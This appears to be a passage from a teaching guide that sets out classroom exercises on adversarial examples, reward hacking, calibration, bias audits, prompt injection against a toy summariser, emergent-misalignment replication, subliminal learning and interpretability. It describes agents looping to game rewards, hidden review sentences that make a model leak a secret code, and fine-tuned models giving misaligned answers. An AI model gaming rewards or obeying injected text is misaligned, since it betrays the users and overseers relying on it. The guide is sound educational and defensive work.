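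Students who edit by hand first can see how much the calculation adds. *UKP-SQuARE* (2023), which describes a tool for teaching students about models that answer questions on a text, proposes a similar comparison between students' own tricks and automated attacks.

With the numbers above, the answer should change once e passes 2 ÷ 39.2, or about 0.051. Random changes move the score much less because they mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.05, random changes of 0.1 would typically move the score by about 0.14, while an attack of the same size would move it by 3.92. The class can discuss why a company that tests its model only with random noise would learn little about attacks.

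Students are likely to make two mistakes. The first is lowering the score of a 7, which makes the model more confident because that score is already negative. They need to raise it instead. The second mistake comes from clipping, which forces pixel values back into the range from 0 to 1. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. A blank pixel with a positive weight should go down, but it is already at 0, so clipping cancels the change. If clipping cancels changes that carry half of the total weight, the score falls by only 1.96, to 0.04, and the model still gives the right answer. Students can avoid the confusion by leaving the values unclipped or by adding up only the weights of pixels that can change in the required direction.

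Reading the altered digits matters because the model hasn't been fooled if people also read an altered 3 as a 7. Researchers disagree about how visible these changes are. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) attacks a logistic regression that separates 0s from 1s and describes the noise as invisible. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that people can see the changes that fool linear models on MNIST, and that these changes look roughly like the difference between an average digit of one kind and an average digit of the other.

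The pattern is hard to interpret partly because the attack changes a pixel whose weight is almost zero as much as the most important one, which produces noise around the edges. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) confirms that this is the strongest attack on a linear model when every pixel has the same limit on how much it can change. It also finds that changing each pixel in proportion to its weight causes nearly as many errors with less distortion. Pairs who finish early can draw both versions side by side and decide which of the two papers they agree with.

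Students then try to repair the model. Halving every weight and the constant term does not help. The drop depends on the size of the weights, so it falls from 3.92 to 1.96, but the score also falls from 2 to 1, and the answer still changes at the same e of 0.051. A repair has to give a larger score for the same total weight.

Adversarial training tries to make a model resist attacks by training it on attacked images. For a logistic regression, this takes only a small code change: subtracting e times the sum of the absolute weights from the correct digit's score before computing the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a linear model has limited room to improve, because it can't give a constant answer around each training image and still give different answers to different images. Adversarial training did, however, cut their neural network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to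 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4%. Training on randomly changed images instead left the error rate at 86% or higher.

### A boat that never finishes the race

The third exercise is about reward hacking. Its second half matters more than its first because students have to repair a faulty reward and then see another pair of students break the repair.

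In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by g to the power t, where g is a discount between 0 and 1. The agent here is a boat at a fork. Finishing the race earns it 10 points and ends the race. Turning into a side channel earns it 1 point immediately and brings it back to the fork two steps later, where it can choose again. The race's organiser added that point because boats are supposed to pass a marker buoy in the side channel.

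A boat that loops forever gets 1 point now and another on every second step after that, which is worth

1 + g² + g⁴ + … = 1/(1 − g²)

Looping beats finishing when this is more than 10, so g² has to be above 0.9 and g above about 0.949.

| Discount g | Value of looping forever | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.26 | Finishes |
| 0.94 | 8.59 | Finishes |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | Loops |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | Loops |

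Students can find the boat's best choice with a short program that estimates the value of both positions and repeatedly improves the estimates.

```python
g = 0.95
fork, away = 0.0, 0.0
for _ in range(500):
    finish = 10
    loop = 1 + g * away
    fork, away = max(finish, loop), g * fork
print(finish, loop)
```

Pairs first work out the value of the loop by hand for two discounts and predict what the boat will do. They run the program to check, then look for the discount at which the boat's choice changes. Next, they have 15 minutes to rewrite the rewards so that the boat finishes. They then pass their rules to another pair, who try to earn as many points as possible in some way the organiser wouldn't like.

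The program can confuse students at two points. At g = 0.9 it prints 9.1 for the loop, not 5.26, because the calculation has the boat make its best choice on returning to the fork. One loop followed by finishing is worth 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, which is still less than 10. At g = 0.95, students who run only two rounds will conclude that the boat finishes, because looping overtakes finishing only in the third round.

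Most of the repairs that students propose leave something for the other pair to find:

| Repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Pay for the side channel only once | At g = 0.95, one loop and then finishing is worth 10.025, so the boat still takes the detour |
| Pay 11 points for finishing | The boat finishes at g = 0.95 but loops at g = 0.99 |
| Lower g to 0.9 | If the finish is seven steps away, it is worth only 4.78 and looping is worth 5.26 |
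| End every race after 20 steps | At g = 0.95, a boat that can see the clock loops nine times and finishes at the last moment, for 10.15 |
| Charge 1 point per step | If sinking also ends the race and the finish is 15 steps away, the boat does better to sink |

A more reliable repair, called potential-based shaping, rewards the boat for progress and cancels that reward if the boat returns. Each position gets a number called its potential. The reward for a move is g times the potential of the new position, minus the potential of the old one. If the fork has a potential of 0 and the side channel has a potential of 1, then at g = 0.95, entering the channel adds 0.95 points. Going back one step later subtracts 1 point, which is discounted to 0.95, so the loop adds nothing overall.

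When students say the boat cheated, the lecturer can ask which rule it broke. It broke none, and its choice was the best one under the organiser's rewards and a discount of 0.95. The lecturer can also ask what would have happened if the team had tested the boat at a discount of 0.9 and someone had later raised it to 0.99 so that the boat would plan further ahead. The boat would have passed every test at 0.9, even though the reward was faulty from the start.

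### The published boat race

Students who can program may want to move on to the boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments. The boat moves around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow adds 3 points, and every step subtracts 1. A separate score, hidden from the boat, counts its clockwise progress minus any backward movement. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prints the map and rules in a few lines of text that a lecturer could adapt.

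The arrows are on alternate squares, so a boat going around the ring reaches one on every second step. So does a boat that cheats by moving on and off the same arrow. Over 100 steps, each earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points. The reward favours neither, so different groups may get different behaviour from the same code. A lecturer who doesn't expect this may spend the hour looking for a bug. Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the fault is as a lack of the shaping described above.

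*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the arrow rewards discovers the exploit. The experiments needed boats that did not use it, so the researchers trained them on the true score instead. They also found that the boat failed to learn the circuit when the discount factor was below 0.9, which gives students another reason not to rely on a low discount factor to fix the exploit.

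Language models can fall into the same loop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models a text version of the race in runs of 50 steps, without describing the goal or the rewards. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two squares after step 36 and continued even after its output described the pattern. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

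This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it may seem. The Qwen model, which raced properly, also earned more of the visible reward, averaging 24.07 of the 25 points possible in 50 steps, compared with 9.43 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini may have been stuck rather than exploiting anything. Students who have done the arithmetic for the ring can work this out from the published averages, so the paper is a good one to assign afterwards.

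### Evidence from classrooms

There seems to be no published classroom trial of any of these three exercises, or of any exercise similar to the one on reward hacking. The closest studies are about adversarial examples, and they mostly report what teachers and experts thought of the material.

*Beyond Black-Boxes* (Broll and Grover, 2023) describes a set of programming activities for high schools. In one, students build a decision tree that detects automated Twitter accounts, then try to change such an account so that the tree classifies it as human. As in the digit exercise, they begin with a model they can read. Seven teachers tried the activities in a 15-hour online workshop in autumn 2021. Six completed the surveys, and their average comfort with AI topics rose from 2.7 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. Another seven teachers were recruited for a week-long workshop the following summer, and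 the response was again positive. The workshops led to changes such as more step-by-step help, but they couldn't show what teenagers would learn, and the activities had yet to be piloted in classrooms.

*Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) presents a game for pupils aged 10 to 15 that combines shortcuts with attacks. Pupils hold up objects or change their clothes and background until an image classifier labels them with high confidence as, say, an astronaut. An empty drinking glass works, perhaps because every astronaut in the training pictures has a round visor. Pupils can look through those pictures for hints and turn on a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the answer. The game runs in a browser and keeps the camera images within the classroom. The paper is explicitly non-empirical and leaves measuring what pupils learn to later work.

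*Panda or not Panda?* (2023) describes AdvEx, an interactive tool for university teaching. Seven specialists in attacks on models, six with teaching experience, explored two attacks for up to 30 minutes each, and the tool's developers then interviewed them. Specialists can spot an error or a confusing display, but they already understand what students would be trying to learn. Bowdoin College's *Adversarial images* shows that attacks on models already appear in college coursework.

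In *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, Young and Krishnamurthi studied whether students in an introductory computing course could usefully analyse systems far beyond their technical knowledge, and whether they would consider both social and technical weaknesses. The study is relevant to whether first-year students are ready for exercises like these, but not to whether an hour with a faulty model improves their thinking.

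The husky study is therefore the closest to a measured result, and it tested explanations on graduate students who already knew some machine learning. A lecturer who uses these exercises should treat the first class as a trial and keep the students' written predictions to see where the instructions or the arithmetic confused them.

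## Classroom exercises with language models

Students can't work out in advance how a language model will fail, as they could with the small models in the previous exercises, and it may answer the same question differently each time. A single bad answer is therefore weak evidence of how often the model fails, so in these four exercises students collect many answers and count the failures.

| Exercise | Answers to collect | Time | Computing cost |
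|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and calibration | 260 | One class | About $0.40 |
| Bias audit | 400 to 1,600 | Two classes | About $1.60 to $6.40 |
| Prompt injection | 270 | Two classes | None on a laptop |
| Replication of a published result | Several hundred | Two or three weeks of homework | Up to $40 a student at Harvard |

The first two costs are for a whole class that pools its answers and pays $10 per million tokens. That price is invented, and the lecturer should replace it with the current one.

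A lecturer can also demonstrate the first three exercises to the class. Tan and colleagues report that some of their students asked for short instructor demonstrations. For the midterm, teams each picked one failure, such as hallucination, and presented a way to measure it and one or two ways to reduce it.

### How often a confident answer is wrong

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To measure both, the class writes 220 questions with known answers and 40 unanswerable ones. Local facts, such as the year the university library opened, make good answerable questions because the model has probably seen little about them and will get some wrong. The unanswerable questions can be about a book a student made up or a number a student wrote on a piece of paper. A second student should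 check that the made-up book doesn't exist.

The model has to give a short answer with a confidence in per cent, or say that it doesn't know. Students switch off web search, record every reply and mark it right, wrong or declined. Suppose the model declines 20 of the answerable questions and answers the other 200 like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points too cautious |
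| 70% | 60 | 39 (65%) | 5 points too confident |
| 90% | 100 | 72 (72%) | 18 points too confident |

The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is (40 × 5 + 60 × 5 + 100 × 18)/200 = 11.5 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error.

Chance can't explain the 18-point gap between 90% and 72%. If the model were right 90% of the time, the number of right answers in 100 would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so 72 is six standard deviations below the expected 90. With only ten answers, a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so pairs of students should pool their results.

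A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy without showing which answers to check. This happens if a model gets 60% of the questions right and states 60% confidence every time. The Brier score takes this into account. For each answer, students subtract the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the confidence and square the difference, then average the squares. Lower scores are better. The model above scores 0.24, while a model that states 90% confidence for half the questions and 30% for the other half, and is right exactly that often, scores 0.15.

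Students score the unanswerable questions separately. If the model invents answers to 12 of the 40, its hallucination rate on them is 30%. They should also report how many answerable questions it declined, in this case 20, because a model that declined everything would never hallucinate. A points system shows the trade-off between guessing and declining. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore scores better than declining only when p is above c/(1 + c). With no penalty, that is true whenever the model has any chance of being right, while with a penalty of 3 it needs a chance above 75%. Students can choose one penalty for a pub quiz and another for a pharmacy, and explain their choices.

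Students can do the same exercise with references. For one project in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025), students had five models draft civil complaints for people without a lawyer. The models invented between 5% and over 30% of the case law, and in most instances they cited cases for claims the cases didn't support. Students therefore need to check both that a source exists and that it supports the claim. One Stanford course gives its law students a failing grade for any hallucination in the final paper.

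### A bias audit with paired prompts

In a paired audit, students send a model two versions of the same text that differ in one attribute. They write 20 short loan applications and copy each one, changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different ethnic group. The model has to reply "approve" or "refuse". Students run each version ten times, which gives 400 answers, and record the difference between the two approval rates for each application.

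Students can learn almost nothing about the effect of names from one application. Suppose the model approves it seven times out of ten with one name and five times out of ten with another. A model that ignored names and approved 60% of the time would produce a difference of two or more approvals in about half of such comparisons.

Averaging over all 20 applications helps. Suppose the differences have a mean of 8 percentage points and a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25/√20 = 5.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −4 to 20 points. The model may be biased, but the data are also compatible with no bias.

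The class now has to choose between writing 60 more applications and running the original 20 another 30 times. Either option would bring the total to 1,600 answers. If the averages stay the same, the new applications would narrow the interval to between 2 and 14 points. The extra repeats would narrow it less, to between about 0 and 16, because they average out the randomness in the model's answers but not the variation between applications.

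Students who haven't studied statistics can get a similar result by simulation. If the name has no effect, each application's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. A short program flips the signs at random and recalculates the average difference, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of these averages are at least as far from zero as the original average, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

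The design can go wrong in several ways:

- With only one name for each group, students may be measuring the effect of that name. They need several names per group, and some extra pairs in which both names suggest the same group, to see how much names matter in general.
- Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of tokens. At zero, ten repeats give little more information than one.
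- If 20 pairs of students each test a different attribute and none has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one pair will find a "significant" result anyway. The class should report all 20.

Before the run, students write down how large a difference would worry them. The lecturer marks the design and whether the conclusion follows from the data, so a pair of students who find no bias can get full marks. If marks depended on finding bias, students would learn to keep trying names until they found a difference.

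The audit detects only the effect of what students changed, so a model that shows no bias when students change applicants' names may still use postcodes. An audit of a chatbot playing a loan officer also does not show what a real bank's system does.

### Attacking and defending a toy summariser

In the exercise on prompt injection, where hidden text acts as an instruction, students attack a short program that summarises documents. The program puts a document and an instruction to summarise it into one prompt, sends the prompt to a small model on the laptop and prints the reply. It can't send email, open web pages or read other files. The prompt also contains a fake customer record with a made-up code that no summary should include.

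Each pair of students writes ten product reviews and hides a sentence in each that is meant to make the model include the code in its summary. They have the model summarize each review three times and count the summaries that contain the code. A one-line search finds most of them, but students should read some summaries themselves in case the model has spelled the code out in words.

The attack can work because the model receives the instruction and the review as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which part to follow. Harvard taught prompt injection alongside SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, but language models have no equally firm separation. The same class covered defence in depth, which means using several safeguards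 because any one may fail.

Students then add a defence and test again. In this invented example, the first defence marks where the review begins and ends and tells the model to treat the text between the marks as data. The second removes the customer record from the prompt, since summarising the review doesn't require it.

| | No defence | Review marked as data | Record removed |
|---|---|---|---|
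| Original attacks that reveal the code | 18 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| New attacks by a pair who know the defence | 17 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Ordinary documents summarised properly | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

A pair of students that repeated only its original attacks would conclude that the first defence reduces the success rate to 10%, even though attackers who know about the defence succeed 30% of the time. Some of the ordinary documents should legitimately contain instructions, as recipes do, because a defence that rejects all such documents makes the summariser worse.

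Removing the record protects the code completely, because the model can't reveal what it never received. But a hidden sentence might still make the model summarize a hostile review as a glowing one, so students should also check whether the summaries are accurate. Students earn marks for the retest and for their reasoning about which attacks remain possible, rather than for a clever attack, which takes luck as well as skill.

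### Replicating emergent misalignment

The fourth exercise suits students who have already trained a neural network. It comes from the preliminary homework for Harvard's course. According to the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, applicants replicated a variant of a study by Jan Betley and colleagues, following later work by Turner and colleagues.

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks so that it would write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

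Chooi, Siwek and Wang explain in their notes on the first class that the effect became practical to study when Turner and colleagues found it in models with only half a billion parameters and with other harmful training data, such as risky financial advice. The homework used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Students can reduce the computing resources needed by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 2,048 × 2,048 table of weights, an addition of rank 16 has 16 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 65,536 trainable numbers, about 1.6% of the original 4.2 million.

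1. Students write down what they expect narrow training to do to unrelated answers.
2. They collect the original model's answers to a set of general questions.
3. They fine-tune the model on a narrow set of bad answers that the lecturer supplies, then ask the same questions again.
4. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence.
5. Students read at least 50 of the answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote them.

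Students may predict the result wrongly, as experts did in a pre-registered survey reported in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. The paper argues that models learn to misbehave generally because this is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving in only one domain.

*Emergent Misalignment Model (Harvard CS 2881 HW0)*, a model card by bigsnarfdude, describes one attempt at the homework and shows what students might see. It reports that after training on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice, the model also told people that diversifying their investments was optional. The card gives examples but no rates, so a reader can't tell how often this happens.

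Step 5 matters because the automatic scores can mislead. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found by manual reading that the usual method overestimates the effect, since it counts some types of answer that don't show broad misalignment, such as bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice.

### What students did next

Valerio Pepe, a student in the course, reversed the experiment to test whether good training in one area could spread to another. In *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), he fine-tuned the homework's model on 6,000 bioethics questions, with answers GPT-4o wrote following four standard principles of medical ethics. He then tested it on 50 questions about environmental policy, with GPT-4o as the judge. The average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 and coherence from 81.8 to 84.9. An earlier attempt with about 600 training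 examples had failed.

The result is interesting but weaker than its narrow confidence intervals suggest. Pepe calculated them by having the judge score each answer ten times, which mainly measures how consistent the judge is. They give little information about what would happen with other questions or a second training run. The judge, GPT-4o, also wrote the training answers, so it may have given higher scores to its own style. Pepe suggested that the gain might have come from quirks of the judge, and compared some answers himself. He preferred the new model's reply on fishing quotas because it was shorter and answered the question.

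His second experiment makes the first harder to interpret. He trained the same model on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary requests, which were not meant to teach ethics. On Betley's questions, alignment rose from 76.6 to about 87.9, a larger gain than the bioethics training had produced on environmental policy. Training on other models' answers left alignment roughly unchanged but cut coherence from 86.7 to 75.4. To show that the bioethics content caused the first improvement, Pepe would also need to put the environmental questions to a model trained on ordinary answers.

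In *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, a replication from a training programme for safety researchers, Tennant, Timm and colleagues tried to repair a misaligned model with further training. A reader made a similar objection, that training on any unrelated text might have worked equally well by making the model forget its bad training. The lecturer should require every group to run a comparison of this kind.

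Another useful requirement is a file that records every model and setting. Chooi and colleagues wrote that Pepe's first experiment used Llama to write the training answers and judge the results, but Pepe reported using GPT-4o for both. Anyone replicating the work from the class notes would have run a different experiment.

The lecturer should also say how closely a replication has to match the original result. In the course evaluation by Harvard (2025), one student wrote that their group was unsure about this for a later replication project and had to ask near the deadline. A workable rule is to give students full marks, whether or not they match the 20%, for running both models on the same questions, reporting the difference with an interval, including the comparison and explaining any failure to find the effect.

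A class without the hardware for training can use models that are already trained. cds-jb's *em-bad_medical-broad* and *em-bad_medical-narrow* are versions of the open model Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on the same harmful medical data. The broad model's misalignment spreads to other subjects, while the narrow model, which serves as the control, was trained with a penalty that kept its misalignment within medicine. Each model's 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, too much for most laptops, so the lecturer may have to collect the answers and hand them out unlabeled. Students can then try to tell which model wrote which answer.

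### A final project on hidden traits

Subliminal learning is a stranger case of training that changes more than it seems to. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained one model on lists of numbers written by another model that had a preference for owls, and the first model picked up the preference. They report that this occurs only when both models start from the same base model.

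Four students in Harvard's course studied subliminal learning for their final project. In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues produced a similar effect without training. Some numbers are "entangled" with an animal, meaning that making the number more likely also makes the animal more likely. When they told a model to love such a number, the probability that it named the linked animal as its favourite rose from 1% to 93%. The effect often persisted when they wrote the number in Roman, Chinese or Thai numerals. In the version with training, they traced the effect to the model's first layer.

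The students also concluded that the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning a single early layer is enough to produce the effect and that rewording the prompts mostly suppresses it. This gives the students' result some support from outside the course.

The prompting experiment is easier to reproduce because it needs only a model whose token probabilities students can read. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, includes a notebook that runs in a browser. Students should test many numbers and animals and report all the results, since a jump from 1% to 93% is impressive partly because someone selected that pair to publish.

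### When the model stops making the mistake

Demonstrations with language models go out of date quickly. Suppose a question made last year's model hallucinate 40% of the time, but makes the new version do so only 5% of the time. If the lecturer asks it ten times in class, there is about a 60% chance that the model never hallucinates. Students may then conclude that the problem no longer exists, even though the model has improved only on that question.

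A provider can update a hosted model (one that runs on the provider's computers) without notice, so the lecturer may not know that anything has changed. Well-known questions are especially unreliable. Models can memorise a fixed set of questions, and developers can train against it, according to a Harvard final project on identifying models by their answers.

The most dependable way to make an exercise repeatable is to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If the lecturer saves the weights, software versions and settings, the model will behave much the same next year. But students may judge current systems by an old, small model, so they should also run some of the same questions on a recent hosted one.

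Saved transcripts cost nothing and can't fail in front of a class. Each should include the date, the model's full name, the settings and every attempt, including those in which the model behaved well. Students can't ask follow-up questions, though, so transcripts work better as a backup than as the exercise itself.

Tests that students write themselves stay useful longest, because each new class brings new local facts, loan applications and product reviews while the scoring stays the same. Last year's questions still help as a comparison. If the hallucination rate has dropped from 30% to 5% on the old questions but is 25% on the new ones, the model may have learned the old questions more than it has learned to decline questions it can't answer.

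### Rules for attacking models in class

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for a system's failures, and students need written rules before they start. UC San Diego taught attacks and defences in the same class and had students try to get past the safeguards of a system called TritonGPT. A lecturer who wants to do this with a system that people use should first get written permission from whoever runs it, though this isn't necessary for the toy summariser.

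The rules can fit on one page:

1. Students attack only the models and programs that the lecturer has listed.
2. They never place hidden instructions where an outside system might read them, such as on a public web page, in an email or in a job application.
3. All names, records and passwords are invented.
4. Programs under attack run in a container without internet access and with no tools beyond those the exercise needs. The lecturer tests the isolation beforehand, which seems a reasonable precaution after the Hugging Face incident.
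5. Accounts for hosted models have a spending limit, and students don't share their keys.
6. Deliberately misaligned models stay on the class's machines, and nobody connects them to a service that other people use.

The lecturer reads the provider's terms before choosing a hosted model. Some providers forbid attempts to get past their safeguards, even for teaching, and some restrict the use of their models' answers to train other models, which could rule out a project like Pepe's. If the terms are unclear, the lecturer should ask the provider or use an open-weight model after checking its licence. Students should know in advance that they may read offensive or dangerous advice and that they can choose another task.

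A student may find something serious, such as an attack that also works on a product people use or a reply that contains a real person's private data. The student should stop, save only what others need to confirm the problem, and tell the lecturer the same day. Trying the attack on the real product would break the first rule. The lecturer, not the student, then contacts the provider through its security address and agrees on a date after which the class may discuss the details. If private data are involved, the university's data protection office also needs to know.

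This can conflict with encouraging students to publish. Students in the Harvard course wrote 11 public posts about their work, and *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* recommends making such work visible because it helps their careers. A lecturer who follows that advice should read every post about an attack before it goes online, and should grade the finding whether or not the student can publish it.

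## Teaching interpretability, from readable models to the inside of a transformer

A bias audit can show students that a model treats two names differently, but not how the model produces the difference. Students can investigate that with interpretability methods. They can learn these methods in four steps, starting with models they can read in full and ending with the inside of a large language model, and a course can stop after any step.

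| Step | What students need | Lab | Wrong conclusion to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a small model | Arithmetic | Choose the first question of a decision tree | A feature the tree leaves out doesn't matter |
| Explain a closed model | Averages, a little Python | Work out Shapley values from four outputs | Removing a feature changes the output by its Shapley value |
| Draw saliency maps | A first machine learning course | Randomise the weights and redraw the map | A map that highlights the animal proves the model recognised it |
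| Look inside a transformer | Vectors and dot products, Python | Copy an activation from one run into another | The layer where the copy works is where the model stores the fact |

### A linear model and a small decision tree

After one training step, the small loan model introduced earlier had a weight of 0.313 for income, in tens of thousands of dollars, and −0.624 for missed payments. For the applicant with an income of $30,000 and two missed payments, income contributes 0.313 × 3 = 0.939 and missed payments contribute −0.624 × 2 = −1.248. Together, these contributions fully account for her score of −0.309.

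A weight's size depends on the feature's units, so the feature with the larger weight doesn't necessarily matter more, though students tend to assume it does. The lecturer can show this by having them rewrite income in dollars, which shrinks its weight to 0.0000313 without changing any prediction. Multiplying each weight by how much its feature typically varies gives a fairer comparison. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and missed payments by one, the results are 0.626 and 0.624, so the two features matter about equally.

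A decision tree sorts applicants using yes-or-no questions. For the lab, students get a summary of 100 past loans, 40 of which ended in default. Each question splits the loans into two groups, and students predict the more common outcome in each group. They then choose the question that leads to the fewest mistakes.

| Question | Yes: repaid, defaulted | No: repaid, defaulted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
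| Two or more missed payments? | 10, 30 | 50, 10 | 20 |
| Lives in the north of the city? | 11, 30 | 49, 10 | 21 |
| Earns less than $30,000? | 20, 30 | 40, 10 | 30 |

The tree splits on missed payments, so many students will conclude that the district is irrelevant. They should then delete the missed-payments column and choose the split again. The new tree splits on the district and makes only one more mistake. If two of the northern borrowers who repaid had lived elsewhere, the original tree would also have split on the district first. Students can see exactly how the tree makes its predictions by reading it, but they learn very little about which other trees would have done as well or why people default.

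### Explaining a closed model with LIME and Shapley values

Students can often send inputs to a model and see its outputs but can't look inside it. LIME, the method from the husky study, makes many altered copies of one input and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The weights of this linear model are the explanation.

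LIME's explanation holds only near the chosen input. Suppose a closed loan model raises the probability of repayment by 10 percentage points for every extra $10,000 of income up to $50,000, and ignores any income above that. For an applicant on $30,000, LIME gives income a weight of 10 points. For one on $80,000 it gives zero, and a student who sees only that case may conclude that the model ignores income. At $50,000, with the altered copies of the applicant spread evenly on both sides, the weight is 5. This is wrong in both directions, since $10,000 more would add nothing and $10,000 less would lower the probability by 10 points. In a good exercise, one student writes a short function like this and another works out the rule from LIME's explanations.

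Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are features. Suppose a model outputs 10 with no features, 30 with only A, 20 with only B and 60 with both. Students add the features in each possible order and record how much each one changes the output:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
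| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A gets 30 and B gets 20, which sum to 50, the full change from 10 to 60. Shapley values always add up to the full change, which makes them attractive for reports to customers or regulators.

Removing A lowers the output from 60 to 20, a drop of 40, but students will probably read A's Shapley value of 30 as the size of that drop. Together, the two features add 20 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley calculation splits that 20 equally between them. A model in which A always adds 30 and B always adds 20 would have the same Shapley values, so students can't tell from the values alone whether features work in combination.

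"No features" also needs a definition, because most models can't run with blanks. Software usually fills the gaps with averages or with values from other people, and the choice affects the Shapley values. Some choices create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The number of feature combinations also doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for ten features to more than a billion for 30, so software has to estimate the Shapley values.

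*Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues, 2022) describes a University of Edinburgh course that teaches these methods to students and working data scientists. According to the paper, practitioners who can't tell the methods apart often fall back on SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values. The course follows an imaginary data scientist who picks each method to answer a question from someone affected by the model. Students practise six methods in notebooks, and their final project has to include at least two that the course didn't teach. This requirement is useful because it makes students read a method's documentation and find its limits for themselves. *Interpretable and Explainable AI*, a course from spring 2026, also covers what SHAP and LIME guarantee, which for Shapley values includes the sum of 50 in the example.

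### Saliency maps and the random-weights test

The simplest saliency map highlights each pixel according to its gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "camel" would change if the pixel changed slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the weights. Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value or otherwise process it to get a cleaner picture.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the maps after each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look different from the trained network's.

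| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | They changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | They still showed the object's outline, but positive and negative areas no longer matched |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | They barely changed |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them until they had memorised more than 95%. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. The researchers point out that if an explanation of a medical scan stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images much like some saliency maps.

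Students can see how this happens with four pixels and a linear model. Two pixels are blank and two are white, with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1.

| | Weights | Weights times pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0.8, −0.2 |
| Random model | −0.4, 0.6, −0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0, −0.7, 0.3 |

A map that ignores the signs shows 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2 for the trained model and 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.3 for the random one. The two look almost the same because the blank pixels are zero whatever the weights are. Both maps show the shape of the digit, which comes from the image and not the model.

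In the lab, pairs of students draw maps for a small network trained on handwritten digits, then randomise its weights and draw the maps again. They shuffle the maps and ask another pair which ones came from the trained network. The exercise takes few extra lines of code, and students learn the point better than from a lecture because they discover that they can't always tell.

Later researchers have disputed how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. It used images with more than one object and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each model was trained to name, and it passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that don't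 modify the gradient during backpropagation respond to randomisation. The doubt therefore applies mostly to methods like guided backpropagation, and it is probably too strong to say that these never reflect the model.

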